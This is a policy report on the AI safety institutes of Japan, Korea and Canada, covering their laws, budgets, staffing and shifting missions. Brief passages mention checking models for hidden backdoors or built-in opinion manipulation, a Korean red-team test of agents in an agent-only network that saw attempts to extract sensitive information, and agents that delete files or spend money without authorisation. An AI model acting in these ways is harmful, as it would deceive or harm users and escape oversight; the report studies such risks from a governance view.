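Japan passed its AI law mainly to help the country develop and use AI, and unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no fines. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened 15 months before the law passed and spent its first two years mostly writing safety guides for companies. In 2026 the government planned to turn it into a much larger body that would test whether frontier models could help people with weapons and cyberattacks. But a government draft also tied the institute's purpose to making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

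### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The government promulgated it on 4 June, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's reasons for the law were that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were anxious about it. The second reason matters for J-AISI because a government that blames slow adoption partly on anxiety can treat safety work as a way to increase the use of AI.

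The Act's stated goals are to improve people's lives and develop the economy. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to, and requires the government to write an AI Basic Plan. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, really addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). It obliges them to cooperate with government policy, but there is no penalty for refusing. The law firm still warned companies not to ignore the subject, because official guidelines fill in the practical rules that the Act leaves out.

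Under Article 16 the government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. If people use an image generator to make fake intimate photographs of their classmates, for example, the government can ask the company how its filters work and advise it to improve them, but the company can ignore both the question and the advice. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports that the government later acknowledged in a draft that some providers had not cooperated.

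The strongest threat in the original plan was to name companies publicly. While the government was preparing the bill, The Japan News reported in *Govt Preparing Bill on Naming Malicious AI Companies* (2025) that the government would investigate malicious uses of AI, advise the companies involved and then publish their names.

The policy of promoting AI is older than the Act, and J-AISI has worked within it almost from the start. On 11 April 2024, two months after J-AISI opened, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*. In the subtitle, the party called for Japan to become the world's most AI-friendly country. The paper had one chapter on competitiveness and another on safety.

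### The Basic Plan and the prime minister's order

The Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune summarises its main aims as "trustworthy AI" and making Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and deploy it. The plan treats AI both as a growth investment and as a way for the country to manage risks.

The government was worried about falling behind. "The gap is becoming more conspicuous year by year," it wrote in a draft of the plan, as quoted in Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). It also wanted to let companies use personal data without individual consent when the purpose was to produce statistics, which would make it easier to train AI models.

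Some members of the government's expert panel asked for numerical targets for AI use and investment, but the government thought it was too early to set them. It did want to double J-AISI's staff of about 30 "immediately". The final plan kept this target, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went further on 19 December, when she gave her ministers six instructions on AI, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced in its draft of April 2026. One was to strengthen J-AISI drastically, with the goal of a staff of 200, like Britain's, and to ensure AI security. Four others concerned government use of AI, Japanese foundation models, new AI services, and investment. The last was to hold an international AI summit in Japan as soon as possible.

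### The revision of July 2026

The government published a draft of a second Basic Plan on 19 June 2026. In the draft, the government warned of a growing danger of cyberattacks using AI, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, Jiji Press reported. It planned to work with other governments and AI developers against this threat, but also described the use of AI agents as directly linked to national power.

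Mythos probably changed the revised plan's content, especially on cyberattacks, more than its timing. In December 2025, almost four months before Anthropic released the model, Takaichi had already ordered a revision, due by summer 2026, to cover investment targets, regulatory reform, training and data. In an April discussion paper, Japan's Cabinet Office listed strengthening J-AISI as one of six themes for the revision, and its working group had begun discussing the subject in February. Some news reports overstated how far Mythos caused the revision. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) treated the update after only six months as a sign of how fast cyber threats were changing. *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화*, in the South Korean newspaper 아시아투데이, called Mythos the direct trigger for the change in policy.

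JANE (2026), a business association, wanted the plan to do more for growth. It asked the government to make public contracts easier for start-ups to win, and warned that unclear rules on fines for misusing personal data could discourage economic activity.

The Cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July, according to One Asia Lawyers. The text submitted to the AI Strategy Headquarters that month keeps the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and is mostly about adoption and development. It projects ¥10.5 trillion of public and private investment in AI for robots and other machines by 2040.

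J-AISI has a larger part in this plan's security measures. The government wants it to:

- evaluate high-performance AI in order to deter threats to the safety of the state, and assess the cyber abilities of particular models;
- write guidelines for the safety and security of AI, including agents;
- collect information from around the world on AI incidents and security flaws;
- help to write international standards.

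The plan also promises a way for ministries to use J-AISI's test results when they revise rules and guidelines. This could matter more than another guide for companies, because safety tests have little effect if nobody has to act on the results. The plan promises J-AISI more technical staff but gives no number.

### The bill to add penalties

The second plan committed the government to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act. On 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group discussed a proposal to impose safety duties on companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance, with penalties for disobeying a government order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

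A week later the group narrowed the duties to high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The duties would also cover foreign companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

On 27 November a government panel on AI strategy outlined a draft bill to amend the Act. Jiji Press thought that the government mainly had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Infobae, partly relying on other news reports, describes how the system would work:

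1. A provider of a high-performance service would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons, and tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it.
2. If the provider's safeguards were too weak, the government would recommend a correction.
3. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a good reason, the government would issue an order.
4. The provider would face a penalty only for disobeying the order or refusing a request for a report.

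A company that released a dangerous model but then obeyed every order would therefore not be fined. The EU's rules are much stricter, because the Commission can fine a developer for the breach itself. Japan's possible fines are also smaller. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum of ¥100 million (about $627,000), although the official outline gives no figure. The EU's limit for a large developer of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, more than 20 times as much.

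Even so, the change would be large for Japan. The Act would still rely on voluntary cooperation in most cases, but the makers of the most capable models would have legal duties for the first time. The government has not settled how quickly they would have to report an incident or whether officials could inspect their premises. It would decide which services to cover based on their capability, perhaps measured by the computing power used in training, and their number of users in Japan.

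Most of the outline concerns misuse by hostile people. But the Kyodo news agency, relayed by Sina, reported that the government also meant the amendment to address AI systems that escape human control. This safety aim would extend the Act to a danger that Japan's safety institute had barely mentioned in its published work.

J-AISI might carry out the technical investigations under the new law, according to Infobae. The government would issue the orders, so J-AISI would not become a regulator like the EU AI Office. But companies would have a strong reason to answer J-AISI's questions, whereas now they can decline.

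None of this is law yet. The government plans a public consultation and expects to submit the bill to the Diet in 2027.

### The institute's first two years

J-AISI started with a narrower job than it has now. The Cabinet Office described its tasks as researching and developing safety standards, working out how to evaluate safety, and cooperating with similar bodies abroad. The list did not include promoting Japanese industry, although Araujo and colleagues found that the institute's early goals included a stronger business environment.

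The institute's definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, transparency and security as well as physical, psychological and economic harm. It therefore includes bias, which the British government excluded from its institute's focus in 2025.

The economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise the IPA, which hosts J-AISI's secretariat. In March 2026 J-AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in six teams covering planning, guides, technology, security, standards and the use of AI in business. By July, according to the institute, it had three teams: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Evaluation now has a named team, which fits the government's plans, but the reorganisation does not show how many people run tests.

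Most of what J-AISI published in its first two years was practical advice for companies. Two of its main guides cover what to look for when evaluating an AI system and how to organise red-teaming. Others cover training data quality and how to respond to incidents caused by AI systems. In March 2026 the institute published two guides for companies' chief AI officers on how to earn the most from AI investments while reducing risks and following the rules.

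In September 2025 J-AISI released free software that companies can use to test their own AI systems. It then brought together about ten companies to discuss how to improve the software. More than 30 organisations joined J-AISI's working groups on robots, healthcare, data quality and certification.

In its report for 2025, J-AISI lists nine projects under evaluation methods and guides. Two of them, the red-teaming guide and a catalogue of known attacks, are mainly about attacks on AI systems. None of the nine descriptions mentions loss of control or AI help with weapons, both of which the British institute set out to test for in 2023. J-AISI's work was useful to an ordinary company that wanted to install a chatbot safely, but very little of it would help the government judge how dangerous the most capable models were.

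The institute blamed some of its difficulties on being a "virtual organization" whose many partner bodies have different rules for handling information, which makes quick decisions hard. Limits on civil servants' pay also made it difficult to hire AI specialists.

### What the Cabinet Office found lacking

The Cabinet Office wrote more bluntly in its draft plan for the institute, dated 7 April 2026, that J-AISI could not build evaluation tools or test AI itself and had produced only guides for companies.

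This is a little too harsh, since the institute had also released testing software. But the Cabinet Office pointed out that NEC and other contractors had built one such tool, which J-AISI published under its own name. Similarly, the National Institute of Informatics created a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI passed it to other countries as its own contribution.

The Cabinet Office also found that J-AISI had failed to become the "command centre" for Japan's national research institutes, which have considerable expertise in AI safety. On security, J-AISI did not check models for hidden backdoors or test whether someone had designed them to malfunction or to influence users' opinions.

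The Cabinet Office wanted a bigger institute, so it had a reason to stress these weaknesses. But J-AISI's own report, published a week earlier, supports the main criticism. The institute promised there to start building an environment where it could evaluate AI as an independent third party, which implies that it did not yet have one.

The same draft credits J-AISI with leading a track on joint testing in the international network. The institute therefore had some experience with tests.

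### A new purpose and three missions

The draft restates J-AISI's purpose. The institute should have the information and technology needed to provide trustworthy AI, and thereby make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. J-AISI had already adopted a similar aim in its March report. The Cabinet Office then derives three missions:

- to serve as a hub for safety information and so help good, trustworthy AI products to spread;
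- to speed up innovation and strengthen Japan's competitiveness, partly through international standards;
- to prevent events that threaten the safety of the state, including harm to people's lives and property from the development and spread of AI, by collecting information and acting early.

The first two missions are mainly economic. The third covers the dangers that safety institutes usually study, but is worded in terms of national security. It's unclear whether the Cabinet Office meant to include harms to people's lives that don't threaten the state, such as a chatbot making a few users ill with bad medical advice.

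Its plan for J-AISI's activities is broader than the three missions suggest. The Cabinet Office divides the work into four areas.

| Activity | Before April 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Creating yardsticks for AI safety | General guides on evaluation and red-teaming | Guides for AI agents and robots; benchmarks for healthcare, finance and education; help with certification |
| Evaluating AI itself | Collecting information on security flaws and incidents | Testing new models for dangerous misuse, starting with language models and moving on to agents and robots |
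| Collecting and sharing information | Advice on incidents and reports on attacks | Studying failures in areas such as power grids; helping with Article 16 investigations |
| Leading international cooperation | Membership of the Network; lectures in training programmes | Joint projects with other institutes and AI companies; technical help for emerging economies |

The help with Article 16 investigations would still cover social harms, including deepfakes, copyright problems and biased decisions in schools and hiring. A roadmap up to the 2028 fiscal year also includes tests of whether models help people make chemical and biological weapons. It has no separate item for loss of control, although it covers a similar risk, accidents with AI in critical infrastructure.

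Access to unreleased models would at first depend on agreements with their developers. J-AISI signed one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, in which the two agreed to share information about evaluation and develop tests together. Takaichi met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the same day, thanked the company for working with J-AISI, and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan.

This could put J-AISI in an awkward position if its tests found a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, because it would be criticising a company whose investment the prime minister wanted. There is no sign that anyone has asked J-AISI to hide a result. The British institute also relies on developers' cooperation. But a legal duty on developers to answer questions would make J-AISI less dependent on their goodwill.

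### The money and the staff

The government's supplementary budget for the 2025 fiscal year provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, more than 20 times the ¥380 million provided the year before. Both sums are additions to a regular budget whose size the Cabinet Office does not give, so J-AISI's total spending probably grew less sharply. Supplementary funding may not be repeated, so the institute cannot easily use it to hire permanent staff.

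J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion is almost six times the $10 million a year that the American centre receives, at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, but less than half of the British institute's initial £100 million. Takaichi said the AI measures in her government's latest economic package came to more than ¥400 billion. If J-AISI's money came from that package, it was about 2 per cent of the AI total.

J-AISI can spend the money on methods for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, guidelines and testing tools for AI agents, and studies for a laboratory that would test frontier models before release. Some of it goes to another national research institute for research on the safety of robots that work near people. This research also suits Japan's plan to lead the world market in AI-controlled robots. The Cabinet Office does not say how the ¥8.8 billion is divided, so we cannot tell how much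 will go to testing frontier models.

The staffing plans fell short of Prime Minister Takaichi's order to aim for 200 people, a goal that does not appear in the roadmap. J-AISI had 31 people in April 2026, including some who also worked elsewhere. The Cabinet Office wanted 60 in the 2026 fiscal year, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year. Even with 100 people, J-AISI would be half the size of the British institute in September 2025, and the British institute was already aiming for 300.

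The first new staff were to include 13 officials seconded from ministries for one or two years. The Cabinet Office listed the jobs it planned to give them.

| Work | Officials |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for healthcare, robots, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| Management, contracts and personnel | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people use AI, including improper uses | 1 |
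| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |

Only three of the 13 would work on security, and none of the jobs is explicitly for testing frontier models. But the list covers only officials on loan, and J-AISI was separately hiring technical staff, mainly researchers. Even if all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would need another 16 people to reach 60, and whom it hires will be better evidence of its priorities than the total.

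In December 2025 the LDP's digital policy group also asked the government to let J-AISI pay more than ordinary civil service salaries and to give it a stable yearly grant, so that it could more easily hire and keep specialists. It proposed that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy, supervise the institute jointly with the ministries that already oversee it. The group wanted J-AISI to go well beyond writing guides for chief AI officers and have the world's AI developers submit their frontier models to it before release.

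### Which plans took effect

Several of these documents look equally official, but the government has put only some of them into effect.

| Plan | Status by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| First Basic Plan, with a promise to double J-AISI's staff | The Cabinet adopted it on 23 December 2025 |
| ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI | The government provided it in the 2025 supplementary budget |
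| April 2026 paper, with the new purpose and the goals of 60 and 100 staff | A draft; the second Basic Plan took up much of the testing agenda but not the staff numbers |
| Cabinet Office as joint supervisor | It required a change in the law; in July the economy ministry and the Digital Agency still supervised the host agency |
| Second Basic Plan | The Cabinet adopted it on 14 July 2026 |
| Penalties and duties for advanced AI providers | An outline of a bill that the government expects to submit in 2027 |

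The most important gap in this record is the institute's current size. It had about 30 staff in March and April 2026, according to the last clear figures. J-AISI's July overview gives no headcount, so it is unclear whether the promised doubling has happened. If the number is still close to 30, the government has expanded the institute's duties much faster than its ability to carry them out.

The new purpose is also less firmly established than the April draft suggests. In July J-AISI described its role as supporting efforts to promote the safe and secure use of AI, and its three main tasks were the same as in its March report. It wanted to balance promoting innovation with reducing risk. This wording gives safety more weight than the draft does, because it makes risk reduction a separate goal rather than a way to make Japan attractive to AI companies.

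### Has promotion displaced safety?

The order of the aims could raise concern about J-AISI's direction. The Cabinet Office describes the institute as a neutral public body that verifies the safety of AI as a third party, but also gives it the purpose of making AI easy to develop and use. Suppose J-AISI finds that a popular Japanese medical AI assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of ten thousand. A neutral tester would publish the result, but an institute that expects the government to judge it by the spread of Japanese AI might prefer to help the company fix the problem quietly while patients continued to use the product.

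The government argues that safety and adoption support each other, because people will use AI more if they have good reasons to trust it. This is true for many ordinary products. A hospital is more likely to buy an assistant that has passed a demanding test, which also benefits the company that made it. The argument is weaker for rare but severe dangers. A model that helps one user in a million to make a weapon may seem trustworthy to everyone else, so its maker could gain customers without fixing the problem.

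Japan's spending on J-AISI is more reassuring than the new purpose. Before 2026, J-AISI could hardly test a frontier model on its own. The new money is partly for building that ability, and the roadmap covers chemical and biological weapons risks, which have little to do with selling Japanese AI. If the government had wanted only to promote industry, it could have spent much less by leaving J-AISI as a publisher of business guides.

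J-AISI has written business guides since its first year, so they don't represent a change in its mission. Its staff were also working on international standards before the April draft linked standards to competitiveness. The draft did make the economic aim more prominent, by moving it from the policy around the institute into the institute's stated purpose.

This only partly resembles the American pattern. Promoting competitiveness through standards is close to the task Lutnick gave the American centre, and the Cabinet Office also wants J-AISI to evaluate AI that causes international concern, which could come to mean foreign models. But J-AISI has not been told to fight other countries' regulations, and the Japanese government is moving toward more regulation at home. J-AISI does not fit the British pattern well either, because it still plans to cover bias and deepfakes.

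The clearest change since 2024 is a shift toward security. In her December 2025 order, Takaichi gave AI security as the reason for a larger institute, and the LDP singled out cyberattacks carried out with AI in its proposals the same day. Mythos then made the danger more concrete, and the second Basic Plan and the planned penalties followed. Economic pressure explains this shift poorly, since Japan already wanted to catch up with other countries when J-AISI was a small office with little money. American pressure is hard to see in these documents, though the Cabinet Office mentions an agreement for the United States to work with Japan on industry standards.

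So far, the government has mostly added to J-AISI, which had been too weak to do much of its original job, so "mission drift" is the wrong term for the change. The risk is that the additions will be uneven. Companies are waiting for guides, benchmarks and certification schemes, while a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons has no customers and may produce results that nobody can publish. If J-AISI reaches 60 people and only a handful of them test frontier models, the economic half of its purpose will have taken priority in practice.

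## Korea: an institute with a basis in law

Unlike the British institute, the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) has its own article in a national law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. But Korea AISI cannot approve or stop the release of a model, and in September 2026 it had only six people for technical evaluations.

### A small institute inside a large one

When the Korean government announced its plan for the institute in May 2024, it hoped both to secure leadership in the global AI race and to limit the harm that AI might do, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*.

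The institute opened that November as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state research body. Its job was to respond to risks from the technical limits of AI, its misuse and loss of control over it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. It signed an agreement with 24 companies, universities and research organisations.

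Only eight ETRI employees worked at the institute at first. The plan was to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim, the first director, said "We are not a regulatory agency" and promised that the institute would not get in the way of AI companies expanding abroad. Helping exporters was therefore one of its aims from the start.

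According to Korea AISI's *Organization*, a web page, the institute has three research sections:

- one studies policy, works with institutes abroad and responds to "AI risks in national security";
- one identifies and classifies risks, evaluates AI and builds the infrastructure for testing;
- one does basic research on AI safety.

The page is undated, so the institute may have had the national security task since it was founded. The task belongs to the policy section, and a different section runs the tests.

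### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, about a month after the institute opened. The Act's purposes, listed in Article 1, include protecting "human rights and dignity", "strengthening national competitiveness" and establishing trust (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, an American research centre, 2025).

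The science ministry, which is responsible for the Act, described it as designed primarily to help the Korean AI industry grow, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Some lawmakers say that 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is about promoting industry (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The Act looks less lopsided by number of articles. In the official translation (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), 17 of the 46 articles are in the chapter on technology and industry, and 10 are in the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness.

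The safety duties for the largest models apply only to what the ministry calls high-performance AI. The threshold is a cumulative total of 10^26 floating-point operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The law firm Cooley describes it correctly, but Lee gives it as operations per second, which is a measure of computer speed. Companies whose models exceed the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report to the ministry on how they do it.

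In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, which would mean these duties applied to no one when they took effect.

The fines are also small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), or roughly a thirtieth of the maximum reported for Japan's planned penalties. According to Cooley, the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which is a stronger measure than a fine. But the ministry promised not to investigate or fine companies during a grace period of at least a year. The first fine therefore cannot come before late January 2027, and the ministry may extend the period.

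Companies had asked for more time. In a survey of 101 AI start-ups in December 2025, 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply, and at least one lawmaker wanted to delay the Act until 2029. Civil society groups complained that the Act did too little to protect people from AI. Korea kept the Act's starting date but suspended its penalties, while the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The difference may have mattered little to a company deciding how much to spend on compliance in 2026.

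### What Article 12 settles

Article 12 of the Act, titled "AI Safety Institute", is in the chapter on the national system for AI policy, not the chapter on industry. Lee summarises the institute's legal task as research and analysis of safety risks, along with cooperation. Cooley describes it as evaluating risks and developing standards. Neither summary includes promoting industry, although that is one of the Act's purposes.

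The government amended the Act on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, but probably did not change Article 12. The article has the same number and title as in an earlier translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI). Its wording could still have changed, but the three articles that the amendment appears to have added are all in the chapter on technology and industry. One concerns help with the cost of using AI products, and the other two concern research institutes for AI technology.

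By autumn 2026 a parliamentary subcommittee had approved another amendment. It would require public bodies to connect their AI training data to a national system, according to OhmyNews' *"AI로 인류 멸종? 한국은 다른 것부터 고민해야 한다"* (2026).

Article 11 provides for a separate body, the AI Policy Center, to support the government's AI policy. 전자신문's *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다* (2026) reported that the centre opened on 30 June 2026 inside a state agency for the information society, and that the background included the national goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. A week later, Lee still described the centre as missing. Having the centre makes it easier for Korea AISI to concentrate on safety, because the ministry can send questions about AI growth there instead.

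### Money and people

In October 2025 Kim said the institute would use "sharply increased" funding in 2026 to expand its testing and work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, an American company (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The size of the increase is unclear because most of the published figures cover much more than the institute.

| Amount | Year | What it covers |
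|---|---|---|
| 9.9 trillion won | 2026 | All of the government's AI projects |
| About 1.4 billion won | 2026 | Two projects on the harms of AI, both under the media regulator |
| More than 6 trillion won | 2027, proposed | The science ministry's spending on AI performance and infrastructure |
| 27.4 billion won | 2027, proposed | The science ministry's spending on AI safety and trust |

South Korea's AI budget for 2026 was nearly three times that of the year before, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* reported that only two of the 533 AI projects for 2026 dealt with possible harms. Both projects belong to the media regulator, so the count leaves out Korea AISI and is weak evidence about it.

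The figures for 2027 are more relevant. The budget for AI performance and infrastructure is 224 times the budget for safety, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party lawmaker, used these figures to accuse the ministry of pressing only the accelerator, as 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) reported.

This ratio exaggerates the problem, because data centres and chips cost far more than evaluators. The safety budget is about $20 million, twice what the American centre receives in a year. But it covers all the ministry's work on AI safety and trust, and Korea AISI may get only part of it.

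The shortage of staff is clearer. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reported that only six people at Korea AISI carried out technical evaluations, citing Lee Jeong-heon, another lawmaker of the same party. About 30 of the institute's researchers attended a workshop in January, so it had roughly reached the size planned at its launch, but evaluators made up only about a fifth of the staff.

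이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compared Korea's six AI safety evaluators with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States. The comparison is a little unfair to Korea, because the British figure looks like the institute's whole staff. Britain's technical staff of just over 100 is about 17 times the size of Korea's team. Six people still could not test many frontier models properly in a year, particularly if they also had to test Korean products.

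### What the institute tested

Kim described the institute's first two years in ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), an interview published on 19 November. The institute had evaluated the safety of models from the government's project to develop Korean foundation models. It had also helped to check AI systems before the National Assembly and Kakao, a large internet company, started using them.

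One reason to test models in Korea is that the same model can do well on a safety test in English and worse on one in Korean.

The institute also tested AI agents with Singapore on tasks such as making payments and writing. In the opinion column *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택*, the consultant 하민회 (2026) describes another experiment, in which the institute built a social network only for agents and ran attack tests on five Korean and foreign models. The agents did not act together, but there were attempts to extract sensitive information. This account is second-hand, and five models in one artificial network cannot show how agents would behave elsewhere. But the test was clearly about safety as well as security, since agents acting together could cause harm that no attacker had planned.

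In January 2026, the US State Department organised a four-day exchange at Korea AISI on how AI might assist with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Eleven Americans took part, including staff from two national laboratories and US CAISI, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The Koreans presented software that automatically writes test questions on these weapons and a method of mapping AI risks to support national security. The participants also visited Korea's defence research agency.

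In October the institute held its first joint technical workshop with J-AISI, where the Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle more than text, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026).

Most of the models and products that Kim named were Korean. He told ZDNet Korea that developers do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate a model, and that Korea would need both diplomacy and new rules to get access before release. Export controls may also block access when a developer is willing to give it. In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha used this to argue for developing Korean models, but it also supports seeking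 an agreement that would let Korea AISI test American ones.

### From theoretical risks to misuse, and then to accidents

In the October 2025 interview, Kim said that the world's leading safety institutes were shifting their focus from theoretical threats posed by foundation models to the malicious use of AI. He was describing a trend among institutes, not announcing a change at his own. The weapons exchange three months later fits that trend, but it did not require a new mission because misuse was already among the risks the institute was founded to address.

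A year later Kim put more weight on accidents. He told ZDNet Korea that governments had to prepare for AI that harms people while carrying out a task, even when nobody means to misuse it. If an agent deletes the wrong files or spends someone's money, the victim may be a person who has never used AI. He wanted people to approve actions that are hard to undo, and other AI systems to monitor agents as they work.

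He also asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share, so that a failure during a test would not spread to other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had each experienced that kind of failure a few months earlier.

The institute was also taking on more everyday harms. On 12 November, it and the science ministry started a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports and passes them on to companies. It planned to open a public website for complaints in early 2027. Kim's examples of such harms ranged from chatbots that addict teenagers to AI glasses that help students cheat in exams. Britain made almost the opposite change when it took bias out of its own institute's focus.

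Sorting complaints from the public could take time that the institute's six evaluators would otherwise spend testing for weapons risks or loss of control. Kim answered that specialist companies should do many of the evaluations, while the institute helped them reach international standards. That could work for teenage addiction, but private companies would find it harder to get the secret knowledge needed to test whether AI models can help with weapons.

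The institute did not change its name in 2026. Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*), national security (*anbo*) and protection against attacks such as hacking (*boan*), so a renaming like the British one would be obvious. The institute's name still included *anjeon* in November, although the institute had used *anbo* for the weapons exchange.

### The drive to become a top-three AI power

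In September 2024, before the institute was founded, President Yoon Suk Yeol launched a committee to make Korea one of the top three countries in AI, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). The next government kept the goal in its action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon used the same "all-out" language in May 2026, as 머니투데이's *"AI 패권경쟁은 국가총력전"…내년부터 '국대 AI'로 보안 강화* (2026) reported.

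When several American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Bae replied that a country trying to catch up was in no position to slow down. Kim Hyun, a ruling-party lawmaker who works on AI law, told OhmyNews that AI systems escaping control were a problem for companies to solve. Views like these may help explain the institute's small staff, but neither politician proposed changing its mission.

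New fears about security changed other parts of the government more than they changed the institute. In January 2026 the internet security agency, KISA, which had 751 employees, planned a new division to counter hackers who use AI, according to ZDNet Korea's *KISA, AI본부 신설 조직 재편...올 예산 3552억*. In May the science ministry decided to develop a Korean AI model for cybersecurity from 2027. *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* (박, 2026) reports that in September the national AI strategy council made security at every stage of AI development a priority, along with AI for defence.

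Korea AISI did not have to become a cybersecurity agency or a promoter of Korean AI, because other bodies were doing both jobs. It does help exporters, and Kim wants foreign governments to accept Korean test results so that companies need not repeat the same tests in every country, but he made a similar promise on the day the institute opened. The evidence suggests that the institute is short of capacity, not that its mission has drifted.

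The law only partly explains this continuity. Article 12 fixed the institute's subject, and a government would probably have to amend the Act in public to give it a completely different job. A minister could not simply announce new tasks, as Lutnick did in the United States. But the law did not set the institute's priorities. The ministry could move four of the six evaluators to a team that helps companies meet foreign standards, and the institute would still be evaluating risks and developing standards, as the Act provides.

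The law also has not secured access to unreleased models, and Kim considers securing it the main task ahead. The science ministry promised in October to announce new AI safety measures in December 2026. A right to test models before release would help the institute carry out its mission more than another statement of its purpose would.

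## Canada's institute

Canada's government changed its tone on AI twice in two years. In June 2025 its first AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". By November 2026 he was calling Canadians' safety the government's "number one priority" (Jäger 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). The Canadian institute kept its name, its mission and much the same kind of research through both changes, but in 2026 Solomon also gave it work that it had little money and no legal powers to do.

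### A research funder in the industry department

The Government of Canada launched the institute on 12 November 2024 to "advance the understanding of risks associated with advanced AI systems" and develop measures against them. The government named disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of misuse. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), written to help the department's minister answer questions in Parliament, also covers bioweapons and the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable systems in line with human objectives.

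The institute is an office inside that department. It oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, but leaves most of the research to CIFAR and the National Research Council. After CIFAR's share, C$23 million of the initial budget remained for everything else, an average of C$4.6 million a year over five years.

Part of the institute's mandate was still undecided at the launch. A senior official told The Logic that it included testing models, but the government did not yet know which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before their release. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* questioned whether the institute would prioritize the most serious risks of the next generation of AI.

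The government already wanted more use of AI in 2024. The institute's C$50 million was about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion package to help researchers and businesses develop and adopt AI. Catherine Régis, a leader of the CIFAR programme, said the programme would choose research questions relevant to industry, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

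### From a proposed law to a strategy for adoption

The government presented the institute as part of a plan that also included a law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It introduced the bill in 2022, but the bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the session of Parliament in January 2025. Mondaq's *Finding The Balance* (2026) explains that this left Canada without an AI law covering the whole economy. The institute, which had never been given any powers, lost the most obvious way for its research to influence binding rules.

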